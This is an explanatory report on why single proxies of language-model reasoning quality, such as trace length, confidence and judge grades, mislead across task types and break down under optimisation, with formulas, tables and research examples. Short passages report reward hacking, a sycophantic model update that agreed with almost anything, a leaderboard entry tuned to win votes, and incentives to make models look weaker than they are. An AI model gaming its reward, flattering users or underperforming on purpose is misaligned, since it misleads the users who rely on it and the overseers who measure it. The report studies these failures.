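# Single measures of reasoning quality: why they mislead across different tasks and fail under optimisation

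## Reasoning scores and Goodhart's law

A reasoning score is a number that AI developers use to judge how well a language model reasons. It may be the length of the model's written reasoning, the model's confidence, the correctness of the final answer, or a grade from another model. Each is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality developers want. That quality, called the target, is sound reasoning that leads to correct and useful results.

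Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For reasoning scores, the regularity is the link between the score and what it is meant to measure, such as a tendency for longer working to accompany better answers. This link may be unreliable from the start, because it differs between kinds of task. It may also weaken when developers select or train models to raise the score.

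### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how to train one. The prompt used in training tells the model to put its thinking between one pair of markers and its answer between another. In one trace, on an equation with nested square roots, the model squares both sides, rearranges, breaks off with the word "wait", and goes back to the original equation to check. During training, the traces grew longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

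The reasoning trace helps the model solve the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. A single pass through a network of fixed depth cannot carry out a search of arbitrary length. Written steps get around this limit because the model can record a partial result and condition later computation on it. An outside observer can also inspect these steps.

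### Why developers fall back on proxies

Inspecting a trace is hard, partly because it means checking for both validity and faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach the answer. A trace can be faithful but contain wrong steps, or be valid without reflecting what the model relied on.

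A program can check validity where the rules are explicit, as in arithmetic or formal proof. Few such programs exist for legal arguments or business plans, so Nwadike and colleagues accept grading against a written rubric there, but as weaker evidence. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment that alters a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes. One round of these experiments cannot establish faithfulness in general, because, as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier tests, faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and trace structure.

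The final answer alone is also weak evidence of reasoning quality. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about the name of a logical fallacy by recalling a definition, without searching for a solution.

Human experts can read only a small number of reasoning traces. For *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026), three experts rated 600 traces on qualities such as logical progression and grounding in the given context. *ReasoningFlow* (2025), which maps how each step in a trace depends on others, uses hand-annotated traces for 30 problems. No panel of experts could grade the roughly 5.3 million outputs from DeepSeek's training run (10,400 steps with 512 outputs each), some of which were tens of thousands of tokens long.

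Cost also affects research on proxies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to know what happens to human approval when a model is optimised against a learned imitation of it. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth, although these scores were themselves a proxy for human approval.

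The table lists the proxies in common use.

| Proxy | What it computes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | The number of words or tokens in the reasoning trace | The trace |
| Confidence | How probable the model's own output is under the model, or a percentage the model states | Access to the model's probabilities, or a question put to the model |
| Agreement among samples | The share of sampled answers that match the most frequent one | Several answers to the same question |
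| Correct final answer | Whether the answer matches a key or passes a set of tests | An answer key or tests |
| Step scores | A grade for each step of the trace | A step scorer, also called a process reward model: a model trained to grade steps |
| Judge grade | A grade for the trace or the whole output | A model judge: a language model asked to do the grading, often against a rubric |

Even the simplest of these measures involves choices. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) measures length by counting only the words in the reasoning portion. It takes the final answer to be the last one the model put in a box or, if there is none, a number after the words "final answer" or "answer". A different extraction rule could change whether some outputs are marked correct.

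Checkers for final answers include exact matching, compilers and proof checkers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hybrids that run tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style or safety. Judge grades vary most because they depend on the rubric. The judge in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) grades logic and brevity, and is instructed not to solve the problem itself. The judge in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) grades validity, consistency and relevance, and is instructed not to infer correctness from a confident style. A long, careful trace with some repetition could score well on logic and badly on brevity, and a single overall grade would hide this.

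Some measures combine two rows of the table. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if at least one of K sampled traces reaches the correct answer through valid reasoning.

### Four uses and the pressure each applies

Optimisation pressure is how strongly developers push to raise a proxy score, whether by selecting outputs or by selecting or training models. It depends as much on how developers use the score as on the score itself, and the same score can work well in one use and badly in another.

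The mildest common use of a reasoning score is to choose among answers. In best-of-n selection, a developer draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, the model might write 16 solutions to a geometry problem, and the user sees only the top-scoring one. Selection does not change the model, so it can only find answers that the model already writes some of the time.

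KL divergence puts a number on how far this moves the outputs. It measures the distance of a changed distribution of outputs from the original one. For each output of the changed model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become, then average. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now always does, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. For best-of-n selection Gao and colleagues use an exact formula:

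KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Selecting the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 gives about 6, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. The growth is slow because selecting from n answers can make any answer at most n times likelier, so the divergence cannot exceed log n.

Training by reinforcement learning applies far more pressure. The developer uses the proxy as a reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase, and each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty to limit it. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning produces much more of it than best-of-n selection for a similar gain, and a model can drift in ways unrelated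 to the reward.

A common method for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and training makes the better-than-average answers likelier and the others less likely. The size of the push on each answer, called its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

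If one of four answers is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. In a group of 16 answers to one question, the size DeepSeek used, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each of eight correct answers gets 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions with so few correct answers can be the hardest ones, where a rare success is a strong training signal. But the formula uses only the reward, so if the rare high score came from a spurious pattern that raises the proxy without improving the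 reasoning, the model gets the same large push towards that pattern.

GRPO usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift from its starting point but put no fixed limit on it.

Benchmark rankings can create optimisation pressure even though ranking finished models doesn't change them, because developers decide which version to release and what to tune it for. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes the launch of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, but the model that earned it was an experimental version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The released model later ranked far lower.

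A rule can also use a score as a limit, forbidding some use of a model that scores above or below a threshold. The developer's incentive to change the score then depends on the consequences of being on the wrong side. This incentive is strongest when the model is just on the wrong side and weak when it is far from the threshold. If the rule sets a maximum score, the developer has an incentive to make the model look weaker than it is.

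### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for purposes of control. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies the paper as the first to mention the law. The British monetary authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money and credit in 1971, and Goodhart called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

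*Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, describes how the law arose. Central banks had each chosen as their target the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down. The oil shock and high inflation could explain some of this, but the breakdowns were worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The account describes the law as a humorous aside based on limited observation, and Goodhart has since told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of academic articles. The law began as an empirical remark, without a theory of when or how fast a regularity should collapse.

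The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea independently, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably has precedence. Campbell's law states that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific test items. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence.

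The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, drawing on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number people aim at, or the proxy in this report's terms.

### Miscalibration and over-optimisation

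A proxy can mislead before anyone tries to raise it. A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers given that score that are correct. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, the score is well calibrated overall. But suppose 50 of the questions were competition mathematics, with 48 right, and 50 were legal analysis, with 32 right. The score is then 16 percentage points too low for the mathematics and 16 too high for the law. Trace length has no percentage attached, but it can be checked in the same way, by counting how often traces of 2,000 to 3,000 words end in a correct answer for each task type.

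Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which the proxy is pushed past the point where the target stops improving or declines. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score, which represented the target, rose, levelled off and then fell. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the mechanisms behind such failures into four variants.

Fixing calibration does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxy reward models by rescaling the scores, and report that this makes no difference to best-of-n selection. Rescaling every score by the same rule keeps the same answer on top, even if a spurious pattern put it there. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, likewise treats finding a metric closer to the true goal as only one of two distinct but related problems in building better metrics.

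DeepSeek limited its use of learned reward models to avoid over-optimisation. For reasoning tasks, it used none because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For general tasks, it had no rule-based checker, so it used learned rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

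Developers can also detect the two failures at different times. Testing the score on a sample of ordinary outputs with known answers will reveal miscalibration before the score goes into use. The same test may reveal little about over-optimisation, because outputs that exploit the score are rare or absent until optimisation produces them. Lambert explains that the usual test for overfitting, which looks for worse results on held-out data, doesn't help either, because an over-optimised model scores higher on the proxy there too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that praised and agreed with almost anything. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials had preferred it. Some expert testers had thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update three days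 after releasing it.

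## Why one score means different things on different tasks

A developer might accept every answer that scores above 0.8 and send the rest to a person to check. This makes sense only if a score of 0.8 means roughly the same thing for a mathematics problem as for a legal question. Often it doesn't, even when nobody has selected or trained models to raise the score.

### Calibration curves for each task type

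A calibration curve gives the probability that an answer is correct at each value of the score. Each task type has its own curve:

P(correct | score, task type)

A developer who ignores task types sees only the pooled curve, which is a weighted average of the separate ones:

P(correct | score) = Σ P(task type | score) × P(correct | score, task type)

The sum runs over all task types. Each task type's weight is its share of the answers with the given score, so the pooled curve depends on which questions people ask.

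Suppose that answers scoring above 0.8 are right 90% of the time in mathematics and 50% of the time in law. If 80% of these high-scoring answers are mathematical and 20% are legal, the pooled accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the score looks well calibrated. With the same model and the same score, pooled accuracy falls to 70% for an equal mix and to 50% for a law firm that asks only legal questions.

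*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) deals with this problem in six domains of factual questions of the form "Name one X that satisfies Y". Accuracy was close to perfect for questions about languages and rivers and much lower for regions and awards. Pooling the questions would let the easy domains dominate and hide poor calibration in the hard ones, so the paper's main figures give each domain equal weight. In the example above, equal weighting gives 70%, which is a fairer summary than 82% but still doesn't match the score for either subject.

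### Confidence on easy and hard questions

Real models show this kind of gap in their stated confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. That nine-point gap averages errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions. Subtracting nine points from every confidence score would have made the underconfidence worse.

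Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty alone. Each prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. The models overestimated it for the one-year range, giving 34.2% on average when the real figure was 9.6%, and underestimated it for the 20-year range, giving 80.5% when the real figure was 92.0%.

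Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models. Their average calibration error on LifeEval was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15 for the six chat models.

Miscalibration can also affect a small part of one subject. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most of the multiple-choice conditions, and its confidence was typically 75% to 85%. But when a patient had conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, and its confidence averaged 72.8%. Nine trials are too few to measure the gap precisely, but someone who saw only the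 overall figures would have concluded that the model was slightly too cautious.

Grades from model judges raise the same issue. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines how a correction fitted in one domain can fail in another, even without optimisation pressure on the judge.

### How pooling can reverse a trend

In the examples so far, higher scores go with higher accuracy. Pooling tasks can also reverse a relationship. In the invented data below, longer traces are less accurate than shorter ones in both mathematics and law, but more accurate when the two tasks are combined.

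| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 of 100 right (90%) | 340 of 400 right (85%) |
| Law | 200 of 400 right (50%) | 40 of 100 right (40%) |
| Both together | 290 of 500 right (58%) | 380 of 500 right (76%) |

Most of the long traces come from mathematics, where the model is usually right, and most of the short ones come from law. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would favour long traces, which would lower accuracy in both subjects.

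*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a milder version in real data on how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning in different languages. Languages with lower average confidence showed greater reliance on the reasoning, with a correlation of −0.97, but within a language the correlation was about zero. Confidence therefore predicted which languages had high reliance, but not which answers within a language did. The same contrast appeared across 216 combinations of measures and models, with an average absolute correlation of 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

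Differences between questions can distort pooled data in the same way as differences between task types. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, point out that harder questions may need longer traces and also have lower accuracy. Long traces would then fail more often even if their length did no harm. To remove this effect, they sampled 16 traces for each question and subtracted the question's average from each trace's length and correctness, so that each trace was compared only with others for the same question.

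### Correlations that change sign between benchmarks

*Think Deep, Not Just Long*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), contains the broadest comparison of length and confidence as scores. They tested eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Three of the four benchmarks consisted of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), and the fourth, GPQA-Diamond, consisted of graduate-level science questions.

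Each model answered each question 25 times, with no instruction about how long to think. For each model and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the answers by a score, divided them into five equal bins and calculated the accuracy in each bin. They then computed the Pearson correlation between score and accuracy across the bins, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one.

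The table gives some of the results. Log-probability here means the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, a common measure of confidence. The last two rows concern the deep-thinking ratio, Chen and colleagues' proposed replacement.

| Score and model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | −0.166 | 0.504 | 0.871 | 0.682 |
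| Length, GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | −0.680 | −0.365 | −0.793 | −0.340 |
| Length, GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | −0.755 | −0.961 | −0.967 | −0.970 |
| Log-probability, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | −0.857 | −0.008 | −0.803 | 0.589 |
| Deep-thinking ratio, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | −0.657 | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Deep-thinking ratio, GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | −0.192 | 0.161 | 0.247 | 0.718 |

Trace length correlated negatively with accuracy in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average correlation of −0.594. The three exceptions all came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. The model's three effort settings use the same weights and differ only in the system prompt, so changing the prompt was enough to reverse the correlation. A plausible explanation is that low-effort traces are often too short, so the longer ones contain work the problem needs, while the longest high-effort traces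 come from attempts that are stuck.

Confidence measures did better on average but were also inconsistent. Log-probability had an average correlation of 0.527, but a developer who checked it for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on GPQA-Diamond and then used it to choose answers on AIME 2024 would tend to choose worse ones. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. Its average correlation was the highest of the confidence measures, at 0.605, but ranged from 0.905 on HMMT 2025 to −0.532 on GPQA-Diamond for the Llama model.

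### The deep-thinking ratio

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a language model's output tokens whose predictions settle late in its stack of layers. After each layer, Chen and colleagues convert the model's internal state into a provisional prediction of the next token. They then find the first layer where this prediction comes close to the final one, meaning a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the distance between two distributions) of at most 0.5. They count the token as a deep-thinking token if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of layers, which in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B means layer 31 or later. Words such as "and" tend to settle early, while the number after an equals sign tends to settle late.

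The ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.687, the highest of any score tested, and it was negative in only two of the 32 combinations, both on AIME 2024. Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to select answers. From 48 answers per question, they kept the half with the highest ratio, measured on only the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025 this gave GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort an accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the computation. On GPQA-Diamond the same procedure gave 74.7%, while selecting by self-certainty gave 76.0%.

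The ratio depends heavily on the choice of distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 using Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 using KL divergence.

The ratio can also mislead when results from different reasoning-effort settings are pooled. Within a single effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, a higher ratio went with higher accuracy, but raising the effort lowered the ratio and increased accuracy on the same benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher effort spreads the computation over more tokens, which enlarges the denominator, and they warn that the ratio might not be comparable across models or modes. Length can distort other measures too. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracks how directly a model's internal states move during reasoning. Correcting for length reversed the sign of the relation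 between directness and difficulty on programming problems, while the corrected effects on mathematics were small.

### What a five-bin correlation can show

A correlation over five bins can reveal a broad trend that the randomness of individual answers would hide, but it doesn't measure how large the trend is. If accuracy in five evenly spaced bins is 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%, the correlation is 1, even though accuracy differs by only four percentage points between the worst bin and the best. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on GPQA-Diamond, length had a correlation of −0.340 with accuracy, yet a vote among the shortest half of the answers was right 73.3% of the time and a vote among the longest half 73.2%.

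A high correlation also does not show that a score is well calibrated. A score can put the bins in the right order on two benchmarks even though answers in its top bin are correct 95% of the time on one and 60% on the other.

With only five points, a single correlation must exceed about 0.88 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the −0.857 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking falls just short. Chen and colleagues average over 30 random seeds, which makes the figures steadier, but each year's AIME still has only 30 questions.

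The sign of a correlation can depend on the scale of the confidence measure. Negative perplexity is log-probability on a different scale, so both measures rank the answers identically and should produce the same five bins. Yet their correlations have opposite signs in nine of the 32 combinations. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlations are 0.616 and −0.677. Changing the scale changes the spacing between the bins, and with only five points, one extreme bin can determine the sign.

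The bins also mix easy and hard questions, so some of the negative correlation for length may reflect difficulty, as Feng and colleagues warn. Because three of the four benchmarks are mathematics competitions, a change of sign between them is weak evidence of a difference between task types. Even between two years of the same competition, the correlation for log-probability in Qwen3-30B-Thinking went from −0.857 to −0.008. The results still show that a good correlation on one benchmark is not enough to justify using a score on another.

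### Longer traces for the same question

Comparing traces for the same question removes the effect of difficulty, and shorter traces still tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues found this in most of the ten models they tested, in both mathematics and science. The pattern was most consistent on hard mathematics questions and mixed on easier ones, where some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and also found that longer answers to the same problem were less accurate.

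A long trace may often be a symptom of an early mistake rather than the cause of the error. *Re²* found that, for most wrong answers, continuing from the first 20% of the trace was already much less accurate than starting again. The reasoning had gone wrong early, and the model rarely recovered. *MolecularIQ* (2026) suggests something similar for chemistry, where failed answers were much longer than successful ones across the ten best models.

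In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-120B solved a geometry problem from AIME 2025 in 3,725 tokens. In another attempt at the problem, it wrote 27,724 tokens, concluded that its assumptions might be wrong, and guessed.

Feng and colleagues tried to identify what makes long traces worse. They had a model convert each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors more consistently than length did. When they removed these attempts from incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially, so the abandoned attempts seem to cause some errors by influencing what the model writes next.

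A token count doesn't distinguish useful words from wasteful ones, and the same word can be either depending on where it occurs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) follows the word "wait" through one reasoning trace. Near the start, it introduced a check that caught a misreading of the problem. More than 1,000 tokens later, it reopened a step that the model had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens.

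### Task types where longer reasoning helps or hurts

Choosing the shorter of two finished traces is different from limiting how much a model can reason. Experiments that change the amount of reasoning test the effect of such limits, and their results vary with the task.

Theory-of-mind tasks ask what someone believes or wants, for example where a character thinks an object is after someone else has moved it. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three such benchmarks. On HiToM, which includes beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. On ToMATO, which uses conversations and stops at two levels, effort made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B did best with a reasoning limit of 2,000 tokens on HiToM and 1,000 on ToMATO.

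Some of the decline on HiToM may simply come from responses being cut off before they reached an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of that length. They also found that it helps to stop a model early and force it to answer. That finding would fit this explanation as well as theirs, which is that long deliberation harms social reasoning.

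In *MMR-Life*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven types of reasoning using questions about sets of everyday photographs. More reasoning clearly helped on analogical questions, where the model applies a known case to a new one, but not on inductive questions, where it infers a general rule from examples. They suggest that long traces suit tasks that need step-by-step work, while induction may benefit from faster thinking. The difference is surprising because models that did well on one type almost always did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.97 across models. Even when accuracy on two task types is closely correlated, length may not mean the same thing on both.

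Questions about images show a similar split between subjects. *When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without a thinking mode on MMMU, a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects. Thinking improved overall accuracy and often helped in physics, mathematics and other subjects that involve calculation. In literature, history and art, where questions depend more on recognition, short answers were often as good or better. For idioms, length may be a poor guide to accuracy. *Stands to Reason* (2025), which tests whether models can tell when an expression is idiomatic, found no consistent relation between the two. Even in the dataset with the strongest correlation, length explained only about 11% of the variation.

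The model matters as well as the task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One is a simple counting question surrounded by irrelevant details. Claude models did worse on it as they reasoned for longer, while o3 stayed nearly perfect at every length. Because the tasks were designed to produce such failures, the results show that the failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

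Even within a single subject, the relationship between trace length and accuracy depends on difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics questions by how often a Qwen3 model solved them. On partly solvable questions, with a success rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers to that question, and was lower for much shorter or much longer traces. Length made little difference on easy and hard questions. This is partly a result of the grouping, since accuracy has little room to vary on questions the model nearly always or almost never solves. Still, a rule such as giving harder questions more tokens can waste tokens on questions the model cannot solve.

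### The case for length

Length is a better proxy when we compare different questions or different models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work in which trace length tracked human response times on seven kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and analogies, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found a weaker relation on visual puzzles, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models. On this evidence, trace length partly measures how much effort a question demands, but not whether that effort succeeds. People and models differed in how often their longer attempts succeeded.

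Li and colleagues found that accuracy across models rose roughly with the logarithm of average response length, so each doubling of length went with a similar gain. There were exceptions, including two open models that wrote long responses but scored poorly. The models also differed in size and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

Stronger evidence comes from changing one model's thinking limit and keeping everything else fixed. *Sanzaru* (2026) did this with teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash models on a cooperative task involving a bomb. Success rose from 20.4% without thinking to 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. The largest gain, from 8.3% to 50.0%, was on problems where the bomb changes during the task and the team must get several actions right. A developer who capped reasoning here because of the results on theory-of-mind tests would have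 lost about half of the successes.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that raising the effort setting often increased spending on reasoning but improved accuracy only slightly. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, reasoning made up 76.7% of the cost at high effort and 85.5% one setting higher.

The results for and against length are compatible because they concern different things. A model may need a large budget to solve a problem at all, yet the shortest successful trace it writes within that budget may still be the best. Length can therefore be a reasonable guide to how much computing power a task will need, even if it doesn't help much in choosing which answer to trust.

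### Rewarding short or long traces

Developers have an obvious reason to train models to write less, because every token costs money. He and colleagues tested what happens when the reward includes length directly. For an answer of length L and a maximum length Lmax, the two rewards were

short reward = correctness − L/Lmax

long reward = correctness + L/Lmax

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

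At first, the short reward made Qwen3-4B's traces shorter, and its accuracy held up. With further training, the average length began to rise again, mainly because incorrect answers were getting longer. He et al. suspect that the constant pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution, so it produced more incoherent output. The long reward lengthened the traces, but later in training, as they grew, the model also repeated the same steps more often.

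The formula for the GRPO advantage suggests that a length term can cause trouble on questions the model cannot yet solve. The model normally learns nothing from a question when all its answers are wrong, but a length term gives those answers different rewards. For example, if four wrong answers have lengths of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the maximum, the short reward gives them −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so training pushes the model strongly towards the shortest wrong answer.

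Rewarding short responses was not always harmful. After training with such a reward, Qwen3-1.7B wrote less on questions of every difficulty, and its accuracy improved on many of the questions it had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy is most sensitive to length on questions a model solves only some of the time.

He and colleagues therefore let the direction of the reward vary by question. During training, their method, CARE, splits the sampled answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half and compares their accuracy. The reward then favours shorter answers if the shorter half is more accurate, and longer answers if the longer half is. If the halves are equally accurate, as when every answer is wrong, the length term disappears. Compared with ordinary GRPO, CARE raised accuracy by up to four percentage points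 on the HMMT 2026 competition. Qwen3-4B also used 37% fewer tokens on average than before training. However, a single extra correct answer in either half is enough to set the direction, so the signal will be noisy when few answers are sampled.

Zeng and colleagues also penalise length selectively. One of their methods applies the penalty only to correct answers that exceed a length limit, and within those only to tokens outside the passages where the model was most confident. After this training, Qwen-8B's average output on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,252 tokens to 2,313, while its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. For the much smaller Qwen-0.6B, accuracy fell from 40.7% to 36.3%. Part of the larger model's gain may be due to the cap of 8,192 tokens on test outputs. Before training, Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so many of its traces probably hit the cap before they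 reached an answer.

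## Four ways a score fails when it becomes the target

When He and colleagues rewarded short traces, the model's wrong answers eventually grew longer. Other scores fail in other ways once developers select or train for them, and the remedy depends on the cause. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant later defined them more precisely:

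- Regressional: the score contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes outputs into a range where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises the score directly, in a way that bypasses whatever linked it to quality.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the score.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, expect these failures to appear in roughly this order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A score that works well for choosing among four answers may therefore still fail as a training reward.

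### Regressional failure: selecting for noise

Suppose a model judge's grade equals the quality of the reasoning plus random noise. An answer can get a very high grade because it is very good or because the noise raised its grade. Noise raised the grades of most top-scoring answers, so they are worse than their grades suggest.

If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score p is

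E[quality | score = p] = p × σq² / (σq² + σn²)

where σq² is the variance of quality and σn² is the variance of the noise. Gao and colleagues give a more general version. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If both variances are 1, it is one half, and a score of 3 predicts a quality of 1.5. On a second task type, where the noise has a variance of 4, the same score predicts a quality of only 0.6.

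| | Cleaner task type (noise variance 1) | Noisier task type (noise variance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality predicted by a score of 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of answers scoring above 3 | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Average quality of those answers | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Average score of the best of 16 answers | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Average quality of that answer | 1.25 | 0.79 |

Suppose a developer has equal numbers of answers from both task types and keeps all those scoring above 3, perhaps to use as training data. About 84% of the kept answers come from the noisier type, because its larger errors push more answers over the threshold. Selecting on the score therefore favours the task type where the score is less informative. The kept answers have an average quality of about 0.96, compared with 1.75 if they had all come from the cleaner type. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the noisier type's share to about 98%.

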